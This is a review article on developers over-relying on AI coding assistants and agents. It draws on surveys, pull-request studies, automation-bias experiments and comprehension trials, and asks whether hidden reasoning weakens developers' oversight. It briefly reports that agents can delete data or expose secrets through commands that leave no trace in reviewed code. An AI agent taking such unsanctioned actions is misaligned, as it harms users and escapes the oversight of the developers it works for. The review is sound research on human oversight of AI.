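# Over-reliance on AI coding suggestions and the effect of hidden model reasoning on developers' judgement and control

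## What does it mean to rely too much on AI code?

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or changes program code for a developer. Early assistants completed the line a programmer was typing, while current ones can take a description of a feature, edit the relevant files, run the tests and return the result. As assistants have taken on more of the work, concern has grown that developers accept their output without checking whether it is right. People had the same concern about automated systems long before AI. Coding assistants complicate the problem because many of the underlying models generate long reasoning before they answer, and the developer may see all of it, a shortened version, or none.

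### From autocomplete to agents

Autocomplete came first. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists Deep TabNine (2019) and GitHub Copilot (2021) among the early tools. These tools suggest the next lines or a whole function inside the editor, and the developer accepts, adapts and runs the suggestion. Each decision is small and concerns a file the developer already has open. With a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT (November 2022), the developer describes a problem in a separate window, reads the reply and copies the code into the project. Copying the code takes some effort and gives the developer a chance to read it.

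A coding agent removes that step. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model calls a tool to read a file, write a file or run a command, receives the result, and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Developers built such loops in 2023, but the models were too weak to sustain them. The best model at the time resolved 1.96% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates the agentic generation of tools from 2025. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. The kinds of tool are becoming harder to tell apart, since Copilot and the editor Cursor have both added agent functions.

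*Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's role as changing from driver to reviewer. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for up to about 40 minutes each, then had them draw their workflow. The researchers started from Sheridan's model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For coding agents they arrived at seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the assets that later tasks will reuse. The developer changes the code directly only when fixing it by hand.

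Some developers delegate nearly all their coding to AI. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logged sessions with coding agents, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions. In another 25.0%, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code or finding bugs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites one practitioner who described running about a hundred agents on a single codebase without reading what they produced.

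### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable when a reasonable check would have led the person to reject it, so a developer can delegate a lot without relying too much. Under-reliance means rejecting good output. Appropriate reliance means accepting good output and rejecting bad output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) say this requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

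*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, because a person with modest trust in a tool may still rely on it to save time. Its programming example is a developer who accepts suggested code with security vulnerabilities despite having the expertise to act differently.

The condition about a reasonable check excludes faults that most careful people would miss, such as one that appears only under a load no test environment can reproduce. Accepting such a fault is closer to bad luck. Other definitions are looser. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, counts any acceptance without sufficient validation as over-reliance, which would include a developer who merges a correct patch without reading it. This habit is risky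 and will probably let a fault through eventually, but counting unread merges measures something different from counting accepted faults.

The same person can rely too much on AI code and too little. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), some participants judged AI suggestions without a live display of the program's running values. Three of them over-relied, accepting a mostly correct suggestion and missing its error, and one of these three never ran the code. Three under-relied after trying to check the suggestions by their runtime values and struggling. One participant was in both groups.

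The concepts of over-reliance and under-reliance come from research on industrial and transport automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit to the mills.

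### Automation bias

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when it is wrong and to overlook problems the system doesn't flag. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, whether the person didn't check it against other information or followed it despite what that information showed. Overlooking an unflagged problem is an error of omission.

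Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six directives. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it.

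The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still followed it against their own instruments. Overestimating its reliability therefore does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Errors did not fall measurably when participants had a second crew member, were told that they must verify each directive, or saw the word "Verify" displayed beside it. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions.

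Findings from students in a flight simulator may not apply equally to professional developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. Both errors still have clear equivalents in code. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives a duplicated routine as an example of commission, and a missing handler or test as an example of omission. Omissions are probably harder to catch in review, because reviewers mostly work from a diff, a display of the lines added, removed or changed, and missing code doesn't appear there.

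### One hundred suggestions

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 90 sound and 10 faulty, and a reasonable check would expose every fault. Developer A accepts all 100. Developer B rejects 12, of which 8 are faulty and 4 are sound. Developer C also rejects 12, but almost at random, so only 1 is faulty and 11 are sound.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 100 | 88 | 88 |
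| Faulty suggestions accepted | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 | 11 of 90 |
| Right decisions in total | 90 | 94 | 80 |

A company that tracks acceptance rates would see 100% for A and 88% for both B and C. B would look identical to C and much like A, although A caught no faults and B caught eight. C makes fewer right decisions than A, who checked nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) supplies the theory behind this. It separates how likely a person is to follow the AI from how well they can tell one case from another, and B and C differ only in the second.

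The acceptance rate and the assistant's accuracy together don't settle whether a developer relies on it too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests that researchers use to call an acceptance rate excessive. The first is whether the rate exceeds the system's accuracy, here 90%, which A's does (100%) and C's does not (88%). The second is whether the person accepts a higher share of wrong suggestions than of right ones. A accepts 100% of both and so does not meet this test, while C narrowly does, at 90% against 87.8%. The third compares wrong suggestions on which the person would have been right alone with right suggestions on which the person would have been wrong alone, so it requires knowing what the developer would have done unaided. Laboratory studies usually find this out by asking people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards, as in 20 of the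 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but programmers seldom work in that order.

The totals in the table also give every mistake equal weight. Let F be the harm from an accepted fault and R the harm from a wrongly rejected suggestion. The total harm is then 10F for A, 2F + 4R for B, and 9F + 11R for C. Leaving aside the time spent on checking, B does better than A whenever F is more than half of R. C does better than A only when F is more than eleven times R, which is plausible for a payment system but unlikely for a throwaway script.

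Reliance is harder to measure with agents because a single request can lead to many rounds of work, some of it good and some not, and the developer may correct, redirect or keep parts of it. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of the work that passes to the tool. It estimates how many steps a person would have needed without AI and calculates the fraction saved, so a task that takes ten steps by hand and six with the tool scores 0.4. In the study, 40 freelance developers built web applications, averaging 0.451 under a one-hour limit and 0.308 under a four-hour limit. The fraction of AI-written code they kept did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished programs less well. However, a high score does not by itself amount to over-reliance, since one cluster of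 developers combined moderate to high scores with good understanding, apparently because they had used the tool to learn.

### Comprehension, judgement and control

A developer who relies on an assistant can lose comprehension, judgement and control. Comprehension is the ability to say what the code does, predict its behaviour, find faults in it and change it. Judgement is the ability to tell whether the code is good enough and suits the project. Control is the power to decide what the software will be and what happens to it during development.

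Writing code by hand tends to test a programmer's understanding because, as Spinellis points out, a programmer who does not understand an unfamiliar system will not get far in changing it. Someone who reviews an AI-written change that has already passed the automated tests faces no such barrier, and may wrongly believe that they understand it.

A developer can lose any one of the three and keep the others. A developer who cannot follow a generated compression routine may still judge it well by running it on thousands of files and comparing the unpacked results with the originals. Another may be able to explain every line of a patch but never ask whether the project needs it. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) describes how a patch can pass its visible tests and still duplicate logic that the project has deliberately kept in one place.

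Developers can lose control even when the code works and is understandable. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studies software engineering students whose course project involved unfamiliar technology and tight deadlines. Some relied on AI to set up the backend, the server side of the application, and so left architectural decisions to it, perhaps without recognising how important those decisions were. Agents extend the problem from code to actions. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code that the developer later reviews.

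### Why hidden reasoning might matter

Besides the diff, a developer may have other records to check against. An action log records what an agent did, such as the files it read, the commands it ran and the results they returned. A work report is the agent's own prose account of what it changed, checked and achieved. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer. Some products instead show a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. Even a full trace is limited as evidence. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of chatbot conversations, caution that exported reasoning text does not reveal a model's internal computation.

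The case against hidden reasoning is that it makes checking harder, so people defer more. A developer who sees only a diff has to reconstruct the assumptions behind it and the alternatives the assistant passed over. That takes time, and *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check. Melo makes a similar argument, in a research agenda that does not test it, about developers who cannot inspect the rationale for a suggestion. Melo also says developers may instead reject useful help because the risk feels too high. Hidden reasoning could therefore turn a developer like B into one like A, who accepts everything, or one like C, who is suspicious of the wrong things.

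A rival possibility is that visible reasoning itself makes people defer. A fluent account of why code is right may persuade the reader even when the code is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have rarely helped people rely on AI appropriately and that many studies found they harmed appropriate reliance. In an experiment outside programming, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An explanation written to accompany advice also differs from a reasoning trace, so these results make the possibility credible but don't establish it for developers.

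The two accounts lead to different predictions. If developers defer because they cannot see the reasoning, showing it should reduce their acceptance of faulty suggestions more than their acceptance of sound ones. If developers find the reasoning persuasive regardless of its quality, showing it should make them accept more of both. Both effects could also occur together if the reasoning helps developers who read it critically and reassures those who skim it.

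## How often is AI code accepted unchecked, and why?

It is hard to measure how much AI code developers accept unchecked, because reading leaves no record. Surveys rely on what developers remember and are willing to admit. Project histories preserve comments and approvals, but a reviewer can study a change carefully without writing anything. Researchers can watch developers read code in a laboratory, but only a few at a time and on artificial tasks. Most developers say they check AI code. Project histories and experiments suggest that many of these checks are light, but it is less clear whether AI is the reason.

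### What developers say

For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. In the survey, 89.8% said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. When asked how, 78.1% said they review it manually, 46.0% said they run automated tests and 32.8% said a colleague reviews it.

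The same respondents gave a less reassuring account of the work around them. When asked about problems they had met, 64.2% named reduced understanding of the generated code, and 47.4% had seen a drop in the quality of code review. When asked about developers in general, 63.5% agreed that they may rely on AI-generated code without proper testing. The respondents may be more careful than their colleagues, or they may only think they are. The wording of the question also matters, since only 3.6% said that they rarely or never verify, but 10.2% ticked "rarely validate" when the survey asked about their methods. One respondent described pushing AI-generated code without review because of a deadline.

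In a second survey, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe more directly about understanding AI-generated code. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

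CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the LeadDev survey and stands to gain if human review looks inadequate. The 26% figure also excludes respondents who were only fairly confident. Reviewers rarely understand every detail of a colleague's code either, so the 58% figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for human-written changes.

Developers also say they are warier of AI code than of human code. Much of the evidence concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to a project. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. They were also more likely to withhold approval of an AI-authored request while they had doubts. If people act as they say, AI-authored pull requests should get more scrutiny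 than others.

### What happens to AI-assisted pull requests

In open-source projects, many pull requests made with AI agents get less review than those people write alone. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents wrote or helped to write on the code-hosting site GitHub, and compared them with 174,567 pull requests by people alone from the same projects and period. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those a person had produced with an agent received no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those by people working alone.

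The gap was widest for newcomers, who had no earlier code in the project. The table compares them with major contributors, who ranked in the top half of those who already had code there.

| Merged pull requests by | No feedback from another person | Average number of reviews | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with an agent | 87% | 0.15 | 0.18 days |
| Major contributor with an agent | 61% | 0.62 | 1.03 days |
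| Newcomer alone | 23% | 5.52 | 3.68 days |
| Major contributor alone | 15% | 4.98 | 2.32 days |
| Agent alone | 2% | 3.21 | 2.42 days |

Projects usually check newcomers' work more closely, and these projects did so when newcomers worked alone. When newcomers used an agent, they waited just over four hours on average, and hardly anyone commented on their work.

Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easier tasks, which need less review, but they did not analyse the tasks. Developers may also have checked the code carefully while working with the agent, before they opened the pull request, and those checks would leave no trace.

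The last row of the table is evidence against a general habit of accepting AI code unchecked. When agents submitted pull requests from their own accounts, projects rejected almost half of them, and people responded to nearly all of those that projects later merged. A human name on a pull request may reassure reviewers that someone has already checked the code.

A response to a pull request does not always include a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which also used AIDev, found that people's comments on AI-generated pull requests were often instructions to the agent, with no separate assessment of the code. Most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

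When people do review AI code, they may put in more work than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could come from greater care or from worse code. Average scrutiny can still be low even if a minority of pull requests take up a lot of reviewers' time.

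Acceptance without changes is even weaker evidence that code went unchecked. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that developers accepted agents' contributions unmodified in 74.1% of cases, but they may have checked the code and found nothing to change. The paper offers stronger evidence in its finding that peripheral developers, who contribute only occasionally, were more likely than core developers to merge an agent's work without running the project's automated checks.

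### Why a control group changes the conclusion

If reviewers check code less closely than they used to, agents may not be the cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories (the stores that hold a project's code and history) before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but reviews also became laxer among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

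The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers wrote five comments per pull request before agents arrived and three afterwards. The agents appear to have reduced comments by two. If comments also fell from five to three in comparable projects without agents, the estimated effect is (3 − 5) − (3 − 5) = 0, because the fall was the same with and without agents.

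After this correction, Awan found one large change associated with agents, a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. All three measures of testing improved by smaller amounts, and coding effort held steady. Awan concludes that developers document and test more once agents are in use. The testing result is evidence against the idea that developers simply stop working. The longer descriptions are weaker evidence of effort, since agents can write them.

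The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without agents. The control group must also be free of AI use, and this one may not be, because a developer who privately uses autocomplete or a chat assistant leaves no agent activity in the repository. If such tools have made developers less careful everywhere, the comparison would treat that effect as a general trend. Awan's study therefore gives no reason to blame the arrival of agents for laxer review, but it cannot rule out an effect from AI assistance as a whole.

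Another study with a control group, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

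Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but comment as much as before. That argument is weak, because reviewers would also comment less if the code got better. They did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the rising approval would be justified if the agents improved over those months.

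Yu and colleagues' control group has a different weakness from Awan's. Once agents take over routine changes in a repository, the pull requests that people still write there may be harder, which would lower their approval rate even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. Awan's controls avoid this problem because they come from repositories without agents. Awan's comparison is therefore better for judging whether agents changed how people review. Yu and colleagues have more direct data on whether people are more lenient towards agents in particular, but can't tell whether that leniency was a mistake. Both studies, like Gao's and Duma's, use AIDev, so the four are not independent of one another. Companies' private projects may also differ.

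### Watching people check

Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which 19 students with programming experience wrote algorithms and built them into a shared project. Twelve worked in six human pairs and seven worked with GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot were more likely to accept suggestions without critically evaluating them, because they assumed the code would work, while the human pairs questioned each other's contributions more often.

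Thirteen sessions with students are limited evidence about professional developers. The comparison also favours the human pairs, because asking a partner to explain something is part of working together. A student working alone with Copilot may have had doubts without voicing them.

Eye tracking avoids part of this difficulty because it does not depend on people speaking. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files. People wrote all of the code before ChatGPT or Copilot existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the same passages to other participants without the label, so any difference in reading came from the label alone.

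Participants looked at code for longer when it was labelled as AI-generated. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage, but made little difference on very short passages. The researchers also measured how far the eye jumped between fixations, because short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. Many participants said they reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but the label had no detectable effect on the length of these jumps.

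The extra time may still have been useful, because in earlier work that Khojah and colleagues cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their own files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label improved the reviews. It suggests that professionals don't relax just because they believe an AI wrote the code, at least when they know their eye movements are being recorded. If reviews in the project histories really were lax, the reason probably has more to do with the conditions in which people review.

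### When a check is worth its cost

Skipping a check can be sensible. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of code contains a fault, *d* the chance that the check would catch it, *C* the cost of the fault if it gets through, and *k* the cost of the check. The check pays when

*p* × *d* × *C* > *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of suggestions contain a fault, that reading a suggestion catches half of the faults, and that a missed fault takes ten hours to find and repair. Reading a suggestion then saves an average of 6 minutes (2% × 50% × 10 hours), so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. If the fault would expose customers' data and take 200 hours to deal with, the limit rises to two hours. This rule helps clarify what counts as a "reasonable check" in the definition of over-reliance. A developer who skips a check that would take more time than it is likely to save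 is not relying on the assistant too much, even if they miss a fault.

If a project already has automated tests, running them takes almost none of the developer's time. With the same fault rate and time lost per failure, tests that catch only 30% of faults are worth up to 3.6 minutes of the developer's time. Reading the code afterwards is then worth a little less, because the tests have already caught some faults. If reading catches half of the remaining faults, it is worth up to 2% × 70% × 50% × 10 hours, or 4.2 minutes. On this reasoning, it is odd that many more of the Bangladeshi practitioners reviewed code by hand than ran tests. Some of their projects may lack useful tests, and some respondents may not have counted tests that run automatically.

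The rule leaves out what a developer learns about the system by reading the code, which matters to whoever changes the system later. It also treats the time spent checking and the harm from a missed fault as if they fell on the same person. The reviewer spends the ten minutes, but a missed fault may harm a colleague, the company or its users, so a reviewer who considers only their own time and risk will check too little.

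### Why people stop checking

Reading code takes more time now that there is more of it. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, the published plan for an interview study, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) note that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task. Careful evaluation can also use up the time the assistant saved, which gives people a reason to look less closely. One developer whom Jahan and colleagues interviewed had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, had still not got to every file.

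People who did not ask for the code do much of this extra reading. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, half of respondents said each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown. The largest group, 45%, called review capacity the main bottleneck in software delivery. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows developers at one company for 28 months through a mandate to use AI, notes that review is mentally demanding and that more pull requests increase reviewers' load.

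Deadlines make it harder to spare time for checking AI code, because a late feature causes problems immediately, while a fault may not surface for months. Among the Bangladeshi respondents, 48.9% had seen unrealistic productivity expectations that they connected with AI-assisted development. A team that plans for AI to halve the work also removes time that someone could have used to review the code.

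Developers take longer to check code that uses unfamiliar technology, and they catch fewer faults. If a developer who does not know the framework would catch only one fault in ten, the limit in the example falls from 6 minutes to 1.2 minutes, which leaves little time to read the code. Developers also tend to want the most help with the technology they know least, so the assistant does the most work where they are least able to check it.

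A run of good results also lowers the developer's estimate of *p*. Some of this is ordinary learning, but a short run is weaker evidence than it seems. If 2% of suggestions are faulty, the chance that 50 in a row are sound is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and it takes a run of about 150 for the chance to drop below 5%. And the developer sees only whether suggestions have caused trouble yet, not whether they are sound. Someone who has stopped checking will count an undetected fault as another success and grow more confident without good reason. The same thing could happen with permission prompts, the requests for approval that an agent makes before it acts.

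### Misjudging the benefit

To apply the rule, developers need rough estimates of quantities they rarely measure. There is good evidence that they can badly misjudge even how much time AI saves them, which is easier to estimate.

METR, a research organisation that studies the capabilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to METR's February 2026 update, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster. They overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR's report on a survey of AI use (2026).

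The slowdown is probably out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and those were presumably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made their time records hard to interpret. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but cannot say by how much.

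The first trial also found a gap between developers' beliefs about their speed and their recorded times. The second trial does not settle whether that gap has narrowed. Self-reported gains remain high, with the median respondent in METR's survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, reporting working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work, possibly because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. METR examined seven people who had reported roughly tenfold gains in value or more. It could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

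These results concern time, so they do not prove that developers misjudge how often AI code is faulty. But their estimates of faults are unlikely to be much better, because they experience the time they spend on a task and never learn about most of the faults they miss. Overestimating the time AI saves can also make developers feel that checking its code wastes that time.

### When a developer cannot evaluate the code

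The rule treats each check as a separate decision, so it leaves out what can happen over a whole project. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, which reports on 43 students at the University of Victoria in Canada, describes a loop that starts with a lack of knowledge. Students who were short of time and had AI set up a system in unfamiliar technology could not evaluate the code, so they stopped verifying it. When faults appeared, they did not understand the code well enough to repair it, so they asked AI for more help, and the amount of code they did not understand grew.

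In one focus group, the moderator asked what students did with AI output that they didn't know how to validate. One said they would try to keep going. Another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded. A student who was stuck checked one model's answer by asking a second model, which gave much the same answer. Another switched to a different agent, which found the fault at once, but the student still hadn't solved the problem independently. One student explained that nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason to distrust it.

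Taken on its own, each student's decision not to read the code was reasonable, because they had almost no chance of catching a fault. Learning the technology might have been worthwhile, since it would have made every later check more effective, but the benefit would have come after the deadline. Many students also lost interest in the work. Some said it no longer felt like their own, which left them with less reason to start learning.

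Some students avoided the loop or got out of it. One who had used the same technology in a work placement reviewed all the AI's code and could debug it. Partway through the course, the teaching staff relaxed the deadlines, reduced the requirements and taught students to work in small, verified steps. One student reported relying on AI a little less afterwards, because the lighter workload left time for research. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much these changes helped. The loop is also the researchers' interpretation of what students told them, and some students found the project pointless for reasons unrelated to AI.

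Professionals may be better protected. Of the 20 developers whom Jahan and colleagues interviewed, 19 said they build their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, though three of them had at first delegated it directly. However, one interviewee who used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar technology could verify its behaviour but not its code. Another described thinking less and depending on AI more, and sometimes pushed code without adequate review. It is hard to know how common such cases are, because fixed-choice survey questions can miss them. In the student study, these questions did not reveal the loop, which emerged only when students described their work in their own words. The figure of 89.8% who say they verify AI code also comes from a fixed-choice question.

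## Do developers understand AI-written code less well?

AI assistance seems to reduce developers' understanding of code they have just produced, and it can hold back their learning of a new library. The evidence on larger existing systems is more limited and shows no clear loss of understanding. These are different kinds of understanding, and experiments do not all test the same one. For example, a developer who builds a booking form may know how the form works without knowing the library behind it well enough to use it elsewhere, or may know both but not know which other parts of the company's system rely on the bookings.

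### Understanding one's own code

The strongest evidence about agents comes from an experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's files directly or a restricted chatbot that could not see the code and offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the chatbot therefore had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

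The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs, seeing only the code snippets included in the questions. Some questions asked which elements the code contained, and others asked what a snippet was for or how the site would behave if someone changed it. The agent users had built more accurate games in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions, even though they had seen diffs of the agent's edits and summaries of its work. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was above 0.80. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user did better than at least 78% of agent users.

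Half of the questions tested recall, which favours people who typed the code themselves. The agent users also did worse at saying what a snippet was for, so recall does not fully explain the gap. Only the questions about the effect of changing a snippet showed no clear gap. This exception matters because predicting the effect of a change is closer to maintenance work than remembering which functions exist. The two groups used different AI tools, so the experiment does not show how either would compare with people who had no AI.

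Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their own games, including a reset button and a new way to win, and this time everyone used the restricted chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better, but they had started with better games. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first game, the original chatbot users did better, so the agent users' weaker comprehension may have hurt them.

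An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The percentages are average scores on the second task.

| | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a finished game | 60% (24 people) | 70% (12 people) |
| Started with an unfinished game | 20% (3 people) | 30% (15 people) |
| Everyone | 56% | 48% |

Chatbot users do better than agent users whether or not they start with a finished game, but agent users have the higher overall average because more of them start with one.

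The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the original randomized comparison. Almost anyone could finish the game with the agent, but a student who finished it with the restricted chatbot was probably a good programmer. When students with equally accurate games are compared, the chatbot group therefore tends to contain stronger programmers. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for scores on a 12-question test of web skills, but a test that short is unlikely to capture the whole difference. The experiment gives good evidence that agent users knew less about their code, but only suggestive evidence that this made the code harder for them to extend.

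Students with better web skills understood more of their code in both groups. With the agent, though, weaker students' games were as accurate as stronger students' games, so a teacher or employer could not have told from the game who understood the code.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) used a crossover design, in which everyone works under every condition, to avoid comparing different people. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model that the researchers hosted themselves with its reasoning mode switched off. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and asked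 participants, who had not known about this task in advance, to find them.

| Program | Faults found | Average search time | Share of found faults that participants said they spotted from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| Produced with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | n/a |

Participants were 20% faster on code they had written by hand than on code they had produced with the assistant, and they found 11% more of the faults. Each program had four faults, so they found about one extra fault for every three programs.

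Oertel and colleagues tested significance for a combined measure, the time taken per fault found, and not for the 20% and the 11% separately. This time was 21.7% lower for hand-written code after adjustment for the person, the task and other factors. The difference is only just significant (*p* = 0.043), with a confidence interval for the reduction of about 1% to 38%. Participants needed 52.3% less time per fault in code they had produced with the assistant than in unseen code, which is a much clearer difference (*p* < 0.001). Prompting for code and fitting it into a program therefore evidently leaves people with some understanding of it.

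Developers who write code by hand have an advantage partly because they remember what they typed. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can notice that a minus has replaced it without understanding the calculation. This memory helps the same afternoon but will probably fade within weeks.

The time lost in searching for faults was also small compared with the time saved in writing the code. Participants took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average to write a program by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant, a saving of about ten minutes. They lost 30 seconds of that when they searched for faults, so it would take about 20 such searches to use up the saving, not counting the harm from the faults they missed. However, each program was a single method, and the time lost may be greater in larger programs. Three participants who saw little or no difference in their understanding of such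 small programs expected the difference to grow with the size of the task.

### Low-effort prompting and automatic acceptance

Understanding varied a good deal among people in the same experiment, and some of the variation was associated with how they used the tool. Balepur and colleagues sorted the agent users' prompts by type. The nine users who had at some point turned the requirements into technical instructions, such as which page element should display a message, averaged 74.3% on the comprehension questions. The 25 who had at some point copied the requirements into a prompt averaged 65.4%. There were only 27 agent users, so that figure is close to the average for the whole group, and only two non-copiers were available for comparison. Asking the agent to explain the code was not associated with better understanding, since the six users who did so averaged 63.5%.

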